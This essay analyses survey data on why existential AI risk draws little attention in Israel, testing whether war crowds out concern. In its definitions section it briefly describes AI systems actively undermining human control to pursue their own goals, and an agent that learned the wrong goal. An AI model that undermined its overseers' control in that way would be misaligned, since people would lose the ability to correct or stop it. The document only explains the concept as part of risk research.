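# War, national security and the low profile of existential AI risk in Israel

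## The claim and four competing explanations

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governments discussed how to control advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and a series of international scientific reports followed. In Israel the subject appears to have little place in public life, although the country has a large technology industry and an army that uses AI heavily. The usual explanation is war. Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, less than four weeks before the Bletchley summit, and Israel has fought on several fronts since.

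People who give this explanation claim that Israelis worry less about existential AI risk than they otherwise would because war and national security take up attention, money or political time. But Israelis might care just as little about AI escaping human control if they lived in peace, in which case the war would not explain their lack of concern. No known survey asked them about it both before and after October 2023. At least three other causes could produce the same low profile: the place of military AI in national identity, the economy's dependence on technology, and a shortage of Israelis who raise the issue.

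### The danger in question

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term only for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively giving control away and AI systems actively undermining it to pursue their own goals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly to include people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if the loss is not permanent.

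Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed many definitions of loss of control, found no agreed one, and instead proposed three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control has the most severe and lasting effects possible, such as human extinction.

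Loss of control and existential risk therefore overlap but are not the same. Even an irreversible loss of control would not always end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes in which humanity survives but stays marginal indefinitely, which would still count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above. A person could also use an obedient AI system to help make a biological weapon without anyone losing control of the AI.

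Most everyday worries about AI concern risks other than loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues list under malfunctions. They put scams, fakes, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons under malicious use, where a person does harm with a tool that works. They treat lost jobs as a systemic risk, and AI can put people out of work by functioning as its makers intended. A targeting program that helps an officer kill the intended target raises grave moral questions, but it is not an example of lost control.

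These distinctions matter when interpreting polls. The Jewish People Policy Institute, a Jerusalem research body, polled Israelis in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, and a quarter said that AI mainly frightened them (JPPI, 2026). They may have been thinking of their jobs, faked videos or extinction.

Existential AI risk is also harder to discuss in Israel because some of its terms already have other meanings in security language. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in defence writing can refer to an enemy seizing a weapon, to stolen information or to a mishap in air combat. "Existential threat" is even more familiar in Israel and usually concerns the state, so an Israeli who hears "existential" probably thinks of Iran before a threat to humanity. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a Tel Aviv think tank, used the phrase in *Existential Threat Scenarios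 to the State of Israel* (2020) to mean a threat to the state's existence, sovereignty and agreed identity.

### Lehman-Wilzig's version of the claim

Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a scholar of political communication at the Peres Academic Center in Rehovot, states the crowding-out claim plainly. Lehman-Wilzig writes in *The Real Long-Term Threat to Israel (and Humanity)* that it makes sense for Israelis to concentrate on the crisis with their neighbours, but that this "prevents us from seeing the real existential threat", which is AI. A second version of the essay, *Israel’s Real Long-Term Threat (Not What You Think)*, names the neighbours as Hamas, Iran and the Houthis of Yemen.

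The threat the essay describes is intellectual decline. It argues that Israel depends on brainpower and that students who let AI write for them stop learning to think. Lehman-Wilzig cites an experiment in which students wrote essays unaided, with a search engine or with AI. The unaided group showed the most brain connections, and the AI group could recall almost nothing of their essays. Israel's economy might not survive such a decline, though one based on farms and factories might.

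AI takeover, by contrast, gets little attention. Lehman-Wilzig puts the chance of AI becoming conscious, with a drive and interests of its own, at close to zero. But the case for taking loss of control seriously does not depend on consciousness. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, which does not require awareness. Whether such errors could grow into a loss of control is a separate, open question, and Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood and timing uncertain.

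The essay provides little evidence about Israel. Lehman-Wilzig asserts that war hides the AI threat but offers no survey, count of news stories or comparison with the years before the war. The essay is even weak evidence against the crowding-out claim. Lehman-Wilzig is an Israeli who has thought about AI for decades and decided, despite the war, that it threatens the country, yet still dismisses the risk of AI takeover. Distraction cannot explain that dismissal. Lehman-Wilzig does not believe in the danger, and an end to the fighting would presumably not change that.

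### The war and its lulls

If war displaces concern about AI, that concern should fall as fighting intensifies and recover as it eases. On 7 October 2023, attackers killed 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and abducted 251 more, according to ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026). War in Gaza followed and spread to other fronts. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran in Operation Rising Lion. An agreement with Hamas that autumn brought back the hostages.

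On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States began a second, larger campaign against Iran, which Israel named Operation Roaring Lion. The opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, and Hezbollah joined from Lebanon. A ceasefire halted the campaign on 8 April.

Israelis voted on 27 October 2026. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The main opposition under Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief of staff, won 48, and Arab-led parties took the other 19. Eisenkot received the mandate to form a government but had not formed one by 4 December, according to *Айзенкот встретился с Герцогом* (2026) on the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. That day the site also ran a headline marking day 1,155 of the war, with action in Lebanon and Gaza.

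The years since 2023 contain peaks and lulls but no period of uninterrupted peace to compare them with. The lull after April 2026 overlapped with an election campaign, which also takes up attention. The war began just as governments abroad were starting to discuss AI safety together, which complicates comparisons of Israeli concern before and after October 2023. A rise in concern after that date would not refute crowding out, since the rise might have been steeper without the war.

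### Worry, attention and rank

There are two separate ideas about how one danger could push out another, one about minds and the other about institutions.

The psychological explanation is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can worry only so much, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, applied it to climate change and gave the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Americans worried more about terrorism and, it seemed, less about the environment and civil liberties. The hypothesis became popular, but *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* reports that researchers have since revised their view of it.

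Weber also distinguishes judging that a danger is serious from feeling alarmed by it. Personal experience causes alarm much more readily than experts' descriptions do. Israelis have experienced rocket fire and military funerals but know AI takeover only from description, so war should worry them more. But people in countries at peace also know AI takeover only from description. Its abstractness may explain why few people anywhere worry much about it, but cannot explain why Israelis would worry less than others.

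The idea about institutions comes from sociology. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, parliaments and other public arenas have limited "carrying capacities", so problems compete for space in them. Drama helps a problem keep its place, which puts slow dangers at a disadvantage. This crowding out can happen even if no citizen's feelings change. A parliamentary committee that spends its week discussing reserve duty has no hours left for AI. Crowding out can also happen within security policy. JPPI's analysts wrote in March 2026 that the Iran operation had pushed even the question of Gaza to the margins.

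Both ideas concern salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among a person's or a government's priorities, which is distinct from belief. Someone may think that AI could well destroy humanity and still rank it below the war, the hostages and the rent. Others, like Lehman-Wilzig, may rank AI very high without believing in takeover at all. War could plausibly lower the rank of AI danger, but it is harder to see why it would lead anyone to think the danger is unreal.

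The wording of a survey can also make one concern appear to crowd out others. Suppose a pollster asks for the single most important problem and 60 percent of people answer "the war". At most 40 percent can then name anything else, even if nobody has become less worried about other problems. Questions that ask people to rate each danger separately avoid this, so they are a better test of whether worry has shrunk.

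### Four causes and what would follow from each

**Displaced attention** is the crowding-out claim itself. If it is right, concern about AI should fall when fighting peaks and recover in the lulls. Concern about other slow dangers, such as climate change, should fall too, since the mechanism isn't specific to AI. The second prediction is the more useful test, because a dip in concern about AI alone could have many causes.

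Another explanation is the **place of military AI in national identity**. Israeli security doctrine holds that a small state must offset its enemies' greater size with a "qualitative edge", which today mainly means superior technology. People who see AI as part of what protects them may find it hard to see it as a danger. Weber reports a related finding from cultural research on risk that hierarchical groups tend to treat technological risks as opportunities. Applying that finding to an army and its admirers is a stretch, but if this explanation is right, concern should be lower among Israelis who feel attached to the army.

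Trust in the army varies enough to check this. In March 2026, 81 percent of Jewish Israelis and 53 percent of Arab Israelis told JPPI that they trusted the army's senior command. But the two groups differ in many other ways, so it would be fairer to compare Jewish Israelis who trust the army more with those who trust it less.

War complicates the comparison because it can both strengthen attachment to the army and distract people. Trust in the command among Jewish Israelis had risen from 70 percent the previous December, and JPPI thought the Iran campaign might be one reason. A drop in concern about AI that same March would have fitted both explanations. Concern about climate change helps to tell them apart, since pride in the army is no reason to worry less about the climate.

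If **economic dependence on technology** is the cause, concern should be lower among those who gain from the industry: its employees and investors, and the officials who rely on its taxes. But familiarity could also explain low concern in these groups. Weber notes that a risk seems smaller when people are familiar with it. Technical experts, for example, have long rated nuclear power as safer than the public does. Software engineers who aren't worried about AI might be protecting their salaries, or they might just be used to the technology. Investors who rarely use AI themselves would be a better test, because they gain from the industry without being as familiar with the technology.

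A **shortage of local voices** could explain the low profile without assuming anything special about Israeli psychology. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, problems have promoters who compete to get them onto the public agenda and keep them there. Geels and Penna, in a 2015 summary reproduced in the blog post *Celebrity status*, describe a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most stay at the margins. Israel has experts, including a nominee on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem research centre, reviewed the 2026 edition. But reviewing an English-language report is very different from pressing the issue in the Hebrew press or the Knesset. If few people do that, concern should be low with or without war, and it should rise when somebody starts, even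 during a war.

The four causes can act together, and one can feed another. Reserve duty might take away the very people who would have raised the alarm, in which case the war would be acting through the shortage of voices. What separates the causes is mostly timing and who is unconcerned:

| Cause | Where concern about loss of control should be low | What should happen in a lull | Other slow dangers | What would count against it |
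|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced attention | Across the public and in politics, most of all when fighting peaks | Concern recovers | Fall and recover too | Concern was as low before October 2023, or holds steady through a peak |
| Military AI in national identity | Among people attached to the army | Little change while the attachment lasts | No effect | People attached to the army worry as much as others |
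| Economic dependence on technology | Among people who gain from the industry | Little change | No effect, unless action on them would also hurt the industry | People who gain from the industry worry as much as others, or more |
| Shortage of local voices | Across the public and in politics, in war and peace alike | No change unless somebody raises the issue | Low only where they also lack advocates | Prominent Israelis campaign on the issue and concern stays low |

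## What Israelis say endangers humanity

More than a third of Israelis think AI seriously threatens the future of humanity, though more worry about nuclear weapons, social media and global warming, according to the May edition of JPPI's *Israeli Society Index* (2026). JPPI surveyed 749 adults, 547 from the Jewish sector and 202 from the Arab sector, between 30 April and 4 May 2026, about three weeks into the ceasefire with Iran.

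Respondents rated each danger from 1 (not a threat at all) to 5 (a very severe threat), and JPPI counted a 4 or 5 as a significant threat. The spread of nuclear weapons was rated a significant threat to humanity by 84 percent of respondents, social media by 56 percent, global warming by 49 percent and AI by 38 percent. Because respondents rated each danger separately, giving nuclear weapons a high rating did not require them to rate AI lower.

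The low profile of existential AI risk in Israel does not simply reflect a public that sees no danger. Weeks after a war, half the public also rated global warming as a high danger to humanity, though such ratings measure how dangerous people believe something is rather than how much they think about it.

Thirty-four percent gave AI the middle rating, the most common choice. JPPI interprets this as ambivalence or caution. Some of them may have had no opinion, since JPPI's results list no "don't know" answers for this question.

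Respondents probably took "the future of humanity" to include harm to children, politics or truth, because social media scored high and few of them can have thought it might kill everyone. They may have judged AI just as broadly, in which case 38 percent overstates the share who fear extinction or a loss of control. The nuclear score may also be ambiguous, because Israelis asked about nuclear proliferation that spring probably thought of Iran, and so of the danger to Israel as much as to humanity.

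### A question from the first week of the Iran war

JPPI had asked about AI two months earlier, at a peak of the fighting. In the March edition of the *Israeli Society Index*, Rosner and Slepkov (2026) told respondents that public discussion of AI's capabilities had intensified and asked which of five positions was closest to their own. Forty-one percent said AI mainly made them curious, 25 percent said it mainly frightened them, and 19 percent said it mainly excited them. Another 11 percent said they did not know enough about it, and 5 percent said they had no interest in it.

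People who were both curious and afraid had to pick one answer, so more than 25 percent may have felt some fear. This also makes the two questions too different to compare, so the rise from 25 percent in March to 38 percent in May does not show that concern recovered once the fighting stopped.

The March survey offers only weak evidence that war displaces fear of AI. JPPI interviewed 100 Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) between 25 and 27 February, just before the Iran campaign began, and everyone else between 2 and 5 March. Among Haredim, 28 percent said AI mainly frightened them, the highest share in any Jewish religious group, compared with 22 percent of Jews overall. Greater fear before the campaign would fit the idea that war displaces fear of AI, but a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 9 points, and Haredim differ from other Jews in much more than their interview date. They were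 also the Jewish group most likely to say that they did not know enough about AI (17 percent).

### Jewish and Arab Israelis

The widest split over AI in the May survey was between Jewish and Arab Israelis. Among Jews, 32 percent rated AI a significant threat and 32 percent gave it a threat rating of 1 or 2. Among Arabs, 57 percent rated it a significant threat and only 15 percent gave it a 1 or 2.

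| Danger | Jews rating it 4 or 5 (%) | Arabs rating it 4 or 5 (%) | Gap in points, with rough margin of error | Jews choosing 5 (%) | Arabs choosing 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 43 | 72 | 29 ± 7 | 21 | 44 |
| AI | 32 | 57 | 25 ± 8 | 14 | 38 |
| Social media | 53 | 64 | 11 ± 8 | 23 | 46 |
| Nuclear weapons | 85 | 80 | −5 ± 6 | 64 | 68 |

The margins of error are at the 95 percent level and come from the standard formula for the difference between two random samples. For AI, that is 1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 547 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 202), or about 8 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because JPPI weighted the answers and drew its Jewish respondents from an online panel. Even if the margins were 50 percent larger, the AI and warming gaps would still be well outside them, but the nuclear gap could be due to chance.

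The AI gap is large but no larger than the warming gap. The 4-point difference between the two gaps means little, because its margin of error would be about 11 points if people's answers on the two dangers were unrelated. The margin is smaller if people who worry about one danger also tend to worry about the other, but their answers would have to match almost perfectly for 4 points to be meaningful. AI ranked last of the four dangers in both communities.

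Arab respondents may have used the top of the scale more freely. The share choosing 5 was higher among them by 24 points for AI and by 23 for both warming and social media. A general habit of choosing 5 would produce similar gaps like these. The question about nuclear weapons is a poor test for that habit, because most people in both communities chose 5.

Other answers suggest that habit is not the whole explanation. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *מדד הקול הישראלי מרץ 2026* (2026), the Israeli Voice Index for March, 51 percent of Arab respondents were "fairly" pessimistic about Israeli democracy and 37 percent "very" pessimistic, so Arab Israelis do not always choose the extreme answer. JPPI's March question about AI had no numbered scale, yet 35 percent of Arabs chose "frightens me", against 22 percent of Jews. The 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. Among Arabs,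 fear was also more common than curiosity, which 29 percent chose.

The interview method differed too. Jewish respondents answered online, while about half of the Arab respondents answered by telephone, and people may use a scale differently when they hear it read aloud than when they see it on a screen. But this effect would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole AI gap. If Arabs who answered online matched the Jewish figure of 32 percent, those who answered by telephone would have to reach about 82 percent to produce the Arab average of 57.

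### Attention, identity and the gap

Attention to the war could explain similar gaps between Jewish and Arab Israelis on AI and global warming, but only if the war preoccupied Jewish Israelis more. That is possible, because Jewish families supply most of the army's soldiers and reservists.

Arabs in Israel, who were more worried than Jews about AI and the climate, also appear to be more worried about security. In JPPI's May survey, 75 percent of Arabs and 56 percent of Jews doubted that residents of northern Israel would be able to feel secure in their homes. In late March, during the Iran campaign, the Israel Democracy Institute found that 62 percent of Arabs were very pessimistic about the security situation, compared with 14 percent of Jews. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among threats, greater worry about security would more likely go with less worry about AI and the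 climate.

This counts against the simplest version of crowding out, but it does not refute the idea. How pessimistic people are about security may not reflect how much they think about it. A reservist may be confident of victory and still think constantly about the war, while someone who despairs of the security situation may have stopped following the news. "Security" may also mean different things to the two communities, and a comparison between groups cannot show how one person's worries change when a war begins.

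The identity explanation correctly predicts the AI gap. In May, 75 percent of Jews trusted the army's senior command, compared with 42 percent of Arabs, and Jews were less worried about AI. But neither this explanation nor the economic one predicts the equally large gap on warming. These totals alone suggest a cause that makes Arab Israelis more worried about many things at once, such as lower trust in the institutions that are supposed to keep people safe.

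The ideological breakdown complicates this conclusion. JPPI's ideological groups seem to consist of Jewish respondents, since their AI scores average out close to the Jewish total. The Arab figures stand beside them for comparison:

| Danger, percent rating it 4 or 5 | Right | Centre-right | Centre | Centre-left | Left | Arab Israelis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 85 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 78 | 80 |
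| Social media | 45 | 49 | 64 | 68 | 59 | 64 |
| Global warming | 21 | 35 | 56 | 82 | 88 | 72 |
| AI | 26 | 34 | 34 | 41 | 34 | 57 |

Jewish Israelis are far more politically divided over warming than over AI. From the right to the centre-left, concern about warming rises by 61 points and concern about AI by 15. The left-wing figures deserve little weight because the sample was probably small. JPPI's *Israeli Society Index for March 2026* (2026) puts the left at about 5 percent of Israel's Jewish population, and the left-wing percentages in the May survey are all close to multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 32 left-wing respondents.

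The Jewish average for warming is low largely because the right dismisses it. Centre-left Jews worry about warming more than Arabs do, and both centrist and centre-left Jews worry about social media at least as much as Arabs do. Every Jewish political group worries less about AI than Arabs do, with the centre 23 points lower. The overall gaps on warming and AI are similar in size but may have different causes. Politics could explain much of the warming gap, while something more specific to AI and shared across Jewish political camps could explain the AI gap.

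That shared cause could be attachment to the army, familiarity with technology or a stake in the industry. Higher Arab concern may have separate causes. JPPI already has the data to test the army's role among Jews alone, since in May it asked the same people about AI and about trust in the army command.

Like the comparison between the two communities, the comparison between ideological groups does not support the attention explanation. Concern about AI was lowest on the right, where 61 percent thought residents of the north would be able to live calmly again, and highest on the centre-left, where 92 percent doubted it. Support for the government may explain part of this pattern, since its supporters have a political reason to think that the war went well.

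### Excitement and trust in 2025

In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), 29 percent of Israelis said they were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, the highest share in the 25 countries surveyed. Another 21 percent were more concerned than excited, 34 percent felt both equally and 16 percent gave no answer. The medians across the 25 countries were 16 percent more excited and 34 percent more concerned.

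Most Israelis (55 percent) were still at least as concerned about AI as they were excited. Despite the country's large technology industry, 36 percent had heard or read a lot about AI, close to the median of 34 percent.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) draws on face-to-face interviews with Israelis. Fieldwork outside the United States ran from 8 January to 26 April 2025, so the Israeli interviews took place in the second year of the war.

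The enthusiasm for AI is concentrated among the young. Poushter and colleagues found that 46 percent of Israelis under 35 were mainly excited about AI and 14 percent were mainly concerned. Among those aged 50 and over, 15 percent were mainly excited and 29 percent mainly concerned. This gap is weak evidence that the war has crowded out concern among young Israelis, who do most of the fighting, because older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries, many of them at peace. Young Israelis are also more familiar with AI, which may explain much of the difference. Among those under 35, 54 percent had heard a lot about it, against 19 percent of those aged 50 and over.

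Israelis are also unusually confident that their state can manage AI. Pew found that 72 percent trusted Israel to regulate it effectively, including 39 percent who trusted it a lot. Only Indians and Indonesians trusted their own countries more. Trust was highest among Israelis who were mainly excited about AI (88 percent), but 64 percent of those who were mainly concerned also trusted Israel to regulate it.

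This confidence is another possible reason for low alarm. Even people who are paying attention and believe AI is dangerous may be calm because they assume the authorities will deal with it. The link could also run the other way, with enthusiasm about AI making people trust regulators more. Pew asked only about regulating the use of AI, and people who trust the state to do that may never have considered whether it could stop a system that had escaped human control.

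### Before the war

None of these surveys has data from before October 2023. The nearest substitute is *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), which used data from 2022 to compare general attitudes to AI in 17 countries. In Israel, 77 percent felt optimistic about AI and 66 percent felt relaxed about it, while 42 to 46 percent felt fearful or worried. About 74 percent were concerned about its risks, above all cyberattacks and the loss of privacy.

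Israeli optimism about AI therefore predates the war. In 2022 Israelis feared AI about as much as Britons, of whom 46 percent were fearful and 44 percent worried. By 2025 Israelis seemed far calmer, with 21 percent telling Pew they were mainly concerned, compared with 39 percent of Britons. That looks like what would happen if the war had crowded out concern about AI in Israel while concern grew elsewhere.

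The difference between the survey questions could produce the same pattern. Gillespie and colleagues let people report several emotions at once, whereas Pew asked them to weigh excitement against concern. Optimism was already much more common in Israel than in Britain in 2022, at 77 percent compared with 53 percent. If Pew had asked its question then, Israelis would probably have appeared calmer than Britons too.

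The 2022 answers do not suggest indifference to AI's dangers. In Israel, 83 percent thought AI regulation was necessary, the highest share in the study, though only about half wanted a dedicated AI regulator, the lowest share. Israelis had the most confidence in the armed forces, universities and international research organisations to develop and govern AI in the public interest (81 to 84 percent). Their trust in the army is weak evidence for the identity explanation, because Australians, Finns and the French also put their armed forces in the top group.

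A second wave of the study comes closer to a true before-and-after measure. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compares worry about AI in 2022 and 2024 across the same 17 countries. *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption* (Knowles, 2025) reports that the later fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Generative AI came into wide use between the two waves, so a change in Israel would, by itself, be weak evidence of the war's effect. Comparing that change with the change in the other 16 countries would be a better test, but it would still measure worry about AI in general, which can mean worry about privacy or work.

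*Who's afraid of AI?* reports on an even narrower pre-war survey, conducted in February 2023, of 502 Jewish Israelis' fear of being replaced at work.

### The question nobody has asked

No known Israeli survey, before the war or since, has asked about losing control of AI. JPPI asked how dangerous AI's development is without specifying the danger. Pew asked about AI in daily life. Other pollsters have asked about particular harms. For example, the Israel Internet Association found that about half of its respondents had seen AI used to attack or smear someone, according to Ynetnews' *One in four Israelis may use AI to decide vote in election*. The 14 scenarios in INSS's *Threat Perceptions Report July 2026* (2026) concern threats to the state.

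American pollsters have come closer. YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. The question is directly about extinction but does not separate loss of control from misuse. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Futurism describes, 67 percent of Americans expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. That result does not isolate loss of control either, since respondents may have had mass unemployment in mind.

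A better survey question would describe loss of control over AI in plain words. Pollsters would need to ask Jewish and Arab Israelis the question by the same method, have them rate other slow dangers separately, and repeat the survey as fighting rises and falls. They can no longer measure what Israelis thought before October 2023, but repeated surveys could show whether concern drops when the next round of fighting begins.

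## What Israelis say endangers the state

In July 2026, 39 percent of respondents to INSS's *Israeli Public Threat Perceptions Index* (2026) picked violent conflict among Israelis as one of the three scenarios that most threaten Israel over the next five years. The same share picked an Iranian nuclear weapon. None of the 14 scenarios they could choose from was about AI.

The index is part of an INSS project called "Existential Threats", led by Yuval Eylon, a reserve brigadier general. INSS surveyed 921 members of the public in February 2026, before the Iran campaign, and another 968 between 28 June and 2 July, almost 12 weeks after the ceasefire. In February it also surveyed 147 experts from research, academia, the defence industry and government.

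### How the index works

INSS's researchers drew up the 14 scenarios early in the project and then checked them against the experts' answers to open questions. INSS does not report what the experts wrote, or whether they had already seen the list. Seeing it first could have influenced their answers, because people who have just answered questions with fixed options tend to repeat the ideas in those options when they answer in their own words, as Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains.

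Each respondent picked three scenarios, named the worst, and rated how likely each was within five years and how much damage it would do to Israel. People who pick a scenario probably take it more seriously than others do, so INSS also had respondents rate randomly chosen scenarios they had not picked, seven per person in February and three in July.

According to INSS's *Methodology and Sample* (2026), the researchers combined the two sets of ratings by weighting the answers of people who had not picked a scenario. If N people did not pick it and n of them rated it anyway, each of those n answers counts N/n times. In July, for example, roughly 880 people did not pick the cyberattack scenario and roughly 220 of them rated it, so each of those 220 answers counted about four times.

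The picks show how respondents rank the scenarios against each other. Each respondent picks three, so the percentages add up to 300 and one scenario can gain only if others lose. The ratings, by contrast, can all rise or fall together.

| Scenario (all figures in percent) | Public picking it, Feb | Public picking it, July | Experts picking it, Feb | Public rating it likely, Feb → July | Public expecting high damage, Feb → July |
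|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent conflict between social groups | 42 | 39 | 58 | 52 → 54 | 66 → 69 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 40 | 39 | 16 | 36 → 43 | 73 → 67 |
| Large missile attack on the home front | 38 | 35 | 16 | 57 → 61 | 66 → 56 |
| Harm to the state's democratic character | 34 | 31 | 67 | 40 → 37 | 66 → 68 |
| Prolonged war on one front | 23 | 27 | 10 | 50 → 59 | 55 → 57 |
| International isolation and sanctions | 21 | 26 | 44 | 26 → 37 | 55 → 60 |
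| Loss of US support | 21 | 22 | 37 | 13 → 26 | 71 → 67 |
| Harm to the state's Jewish character | 22 | 19 | 5 | 18 → 18 | 49 → 48 |
| Large natural disaster | 14 | 14 | 10 | 23 → 25 | 63 → 64 |
| War with a regional coalition | 12 | 13 | 10 | 28 → 29 | 52 → 51 |
| Falling economic productivity due to demographic change | 4 | 12 | 9 | 13 → 24 | 28 → 44 |
| Cyberattack and foreign influence online | 12 | 9 | 4 | 35 → 44 | 44 → 34 |
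| Damage to infrastructure and supply chains | 11 | 9 | 10 | 16 → 19 | 53 → 50 |
| Worsening effects of climate change | 6 | 5 | 3 | 31 → 33 | 36 → 35 |

### What a missing scenario can show

The scenario closest to AI involves cyberattacks and foreign influence, though an attacker who used AI would be misusing it rather than losing control of it.

Members of the public could not choose AI, so their picks don't show where Israelis would rank it. People seldom name something outside a list even when they are free to. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Only 8 percent of those who heard five options named something else, but 43 percent of those who answered in their own words named an issue outside those five.

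The omission is better evidence about the people who wrote and checked the list. They included climate change, so they were willing to list a slow danger that few people rank highly. They also work at an institute that discusses AI. Ariel Sobelman gave a lecture called "AI in Decline" at the INSS conference in 2025, and INSS researchers have criticised the government's AI policy. AI is most likely missing because few of the 147 experts raised it as a separate threat to Israel. But some may have raised it, and INSS may have counted their answers under cyberattacks. INSS could settle the question by publishing the open answers.

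An expert who fears losing control of AI could still reasonably have left it out, because INSS asked for threats to Israel within five years. The expert might expect the danger later, or see it as a threat to everyone rather than to Israel in particular.

Wording of this kind can keep a danger almost entirely out of survey answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found this in experiments on global warming, reported in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. When asked to name the most important problem facing the country today, 1 percent of Americans named global warming or the environment. The share rose to 7 percent when they were asked about the world today, and to 14 percent for the world in the future. It reached 25 percent, the highest for any problem, when they were asked to name the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted to stop it.

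In a larger experiment, Yeager and colleagues tested each change of wording separately. Asking about the world instead of the country added 10 points, and asking about the future instead of today added 6. If the same is true of concern about AI, INSS's focus on Israel may hide more of it than the five-year limit does.

The time limit probably matters too. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th among risks over the next two years but 5th over the next ten. That broad category includes effects on jobs, so its rank does not show where respondents would have placed loss of control.

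In JPPI's May survey, 49 percent of Israelis rated global warming a significant threat to humanity, but in July only 5 percent picked climate change as one of the top three threats to Israel. Much of the gap comes from the limit of three choices. When INSS asked people to rate the climate scenario separately, 35 percent expected it to do high or very high damage to Israel. A danger can therefore come last in the index while a third of the public takes it seriously, and the same could be true of AI.

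News coverage of a survey can also leave out slow dangers. INSS presented the index at a conference that the news site ynet co-hosted, but ynet (2026) reported on only seven of the 14 scenarios, leaving out climate change and cyberattacks. Hilgartner and Bosk describe this competition for limited space. An AI scenario that as few respondents picked as those two would probably have been left out as well.

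### Before and after the Iran war

The Iran war does not appear to have had a lasting effect on which dangers Israelis put first. Military scenarios gained almost no picks at the expense of slower dangers between February and July. In both months, the average respondent gave about 1.1 of their three picks to one of the four plainly military scenarios, which were a nuclear Iran, a missile attack, a prolonged war and a war with a regional coalition. Their combined share was 113 of 300 percentage points in February and 114 in July.

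The public ranked the threats in nearly the same order in July as in February, before the war. The rank correlation between the two months is about 0.95, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the public and the experts in February is only about 0.7, so the public's July ranking was much closer to its own prewar ranking than to the experts'. Climate change held steady in how often people picked it, how likely they thought it was and how much damage they expected from it.

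People were still reacting to events. The share who thought Israel was likely to lose US support doubled from 13 to 26 percent. More people thought Iran was likely to get nuclear weapons, but fewer expected high damage if it did. Expected damage from a missile attack fell by 10 points, perhaps because Israelis had just lived through one. Yet in both months, 19 percent named a nuclear Iran as the worst threat.

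The share of respondents who picked cyberattack and foreign influence fell from 12 to 9 percent, the only statistically significant fall for any scenario. INSS's *Cyberattack and Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026) suggests that the public now sees other threats as more significant. But part of the fall could come from a change in the questionnaire. INSS added the word "economic" to the scenario about falling productivity to make clear that it didn't mean birth rates, and that scenario's share rose from 4 to 12 percent, 8 points that had to come from other scenarios.

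People also came to expect less damage from a cyberattack, even though more of them thought one was likely. This change in belief could explain the lower rank even if attention was not in short supply.

The comparison between February and July counts against the idea that one more campaign makes Israelis rank slow dangers lower for long, but it is a weak test of the broader claim about war. INSS did both surveys during lulls, so neither captures what people thought about while missiles were falling. Both also came more than two years after October 2023. If the Hamas attack had permanently lowered the ranking of slow dangers, they would have been equally low in both surveys.

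### Division at home

Much of what Israelis fear is not war, which is the bigger difficulty with using war alone to explain the low profile of AI risk. In July, 45 percent were very concerned about tensions within Israeli society, compared with 23 percent about external threats. As many people picked internal conflict as a nuclear Iran, and harm to democracy was only 8 points behind.

The experts were even less focused on war. Sixty-seven percent picked harm to democracy and 58 percent internal conflict, compared with 16 percent for a nuclear Iran. The 9-point gap between harm to democracy and internal conflict is small for a group of 147 people, but it widened when the experts named a single worst threat. Forty-five percent chose harm to democracy, 20 percent internal conflict and 3 percent a nuclear Iran.

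On average, each expert picked only about half of one of the four military scenarios. Their worries were mostly about Israel's politics and its standing abroad. If fear of enemy attack kept people from thinking about AI, these experts should have been more likely than the public to think of it. Yet their open answers did not lead INSS to add AI to the list. The experts may not represent Israeli experts in general, and INSS surveyed them before the Iran campaign.

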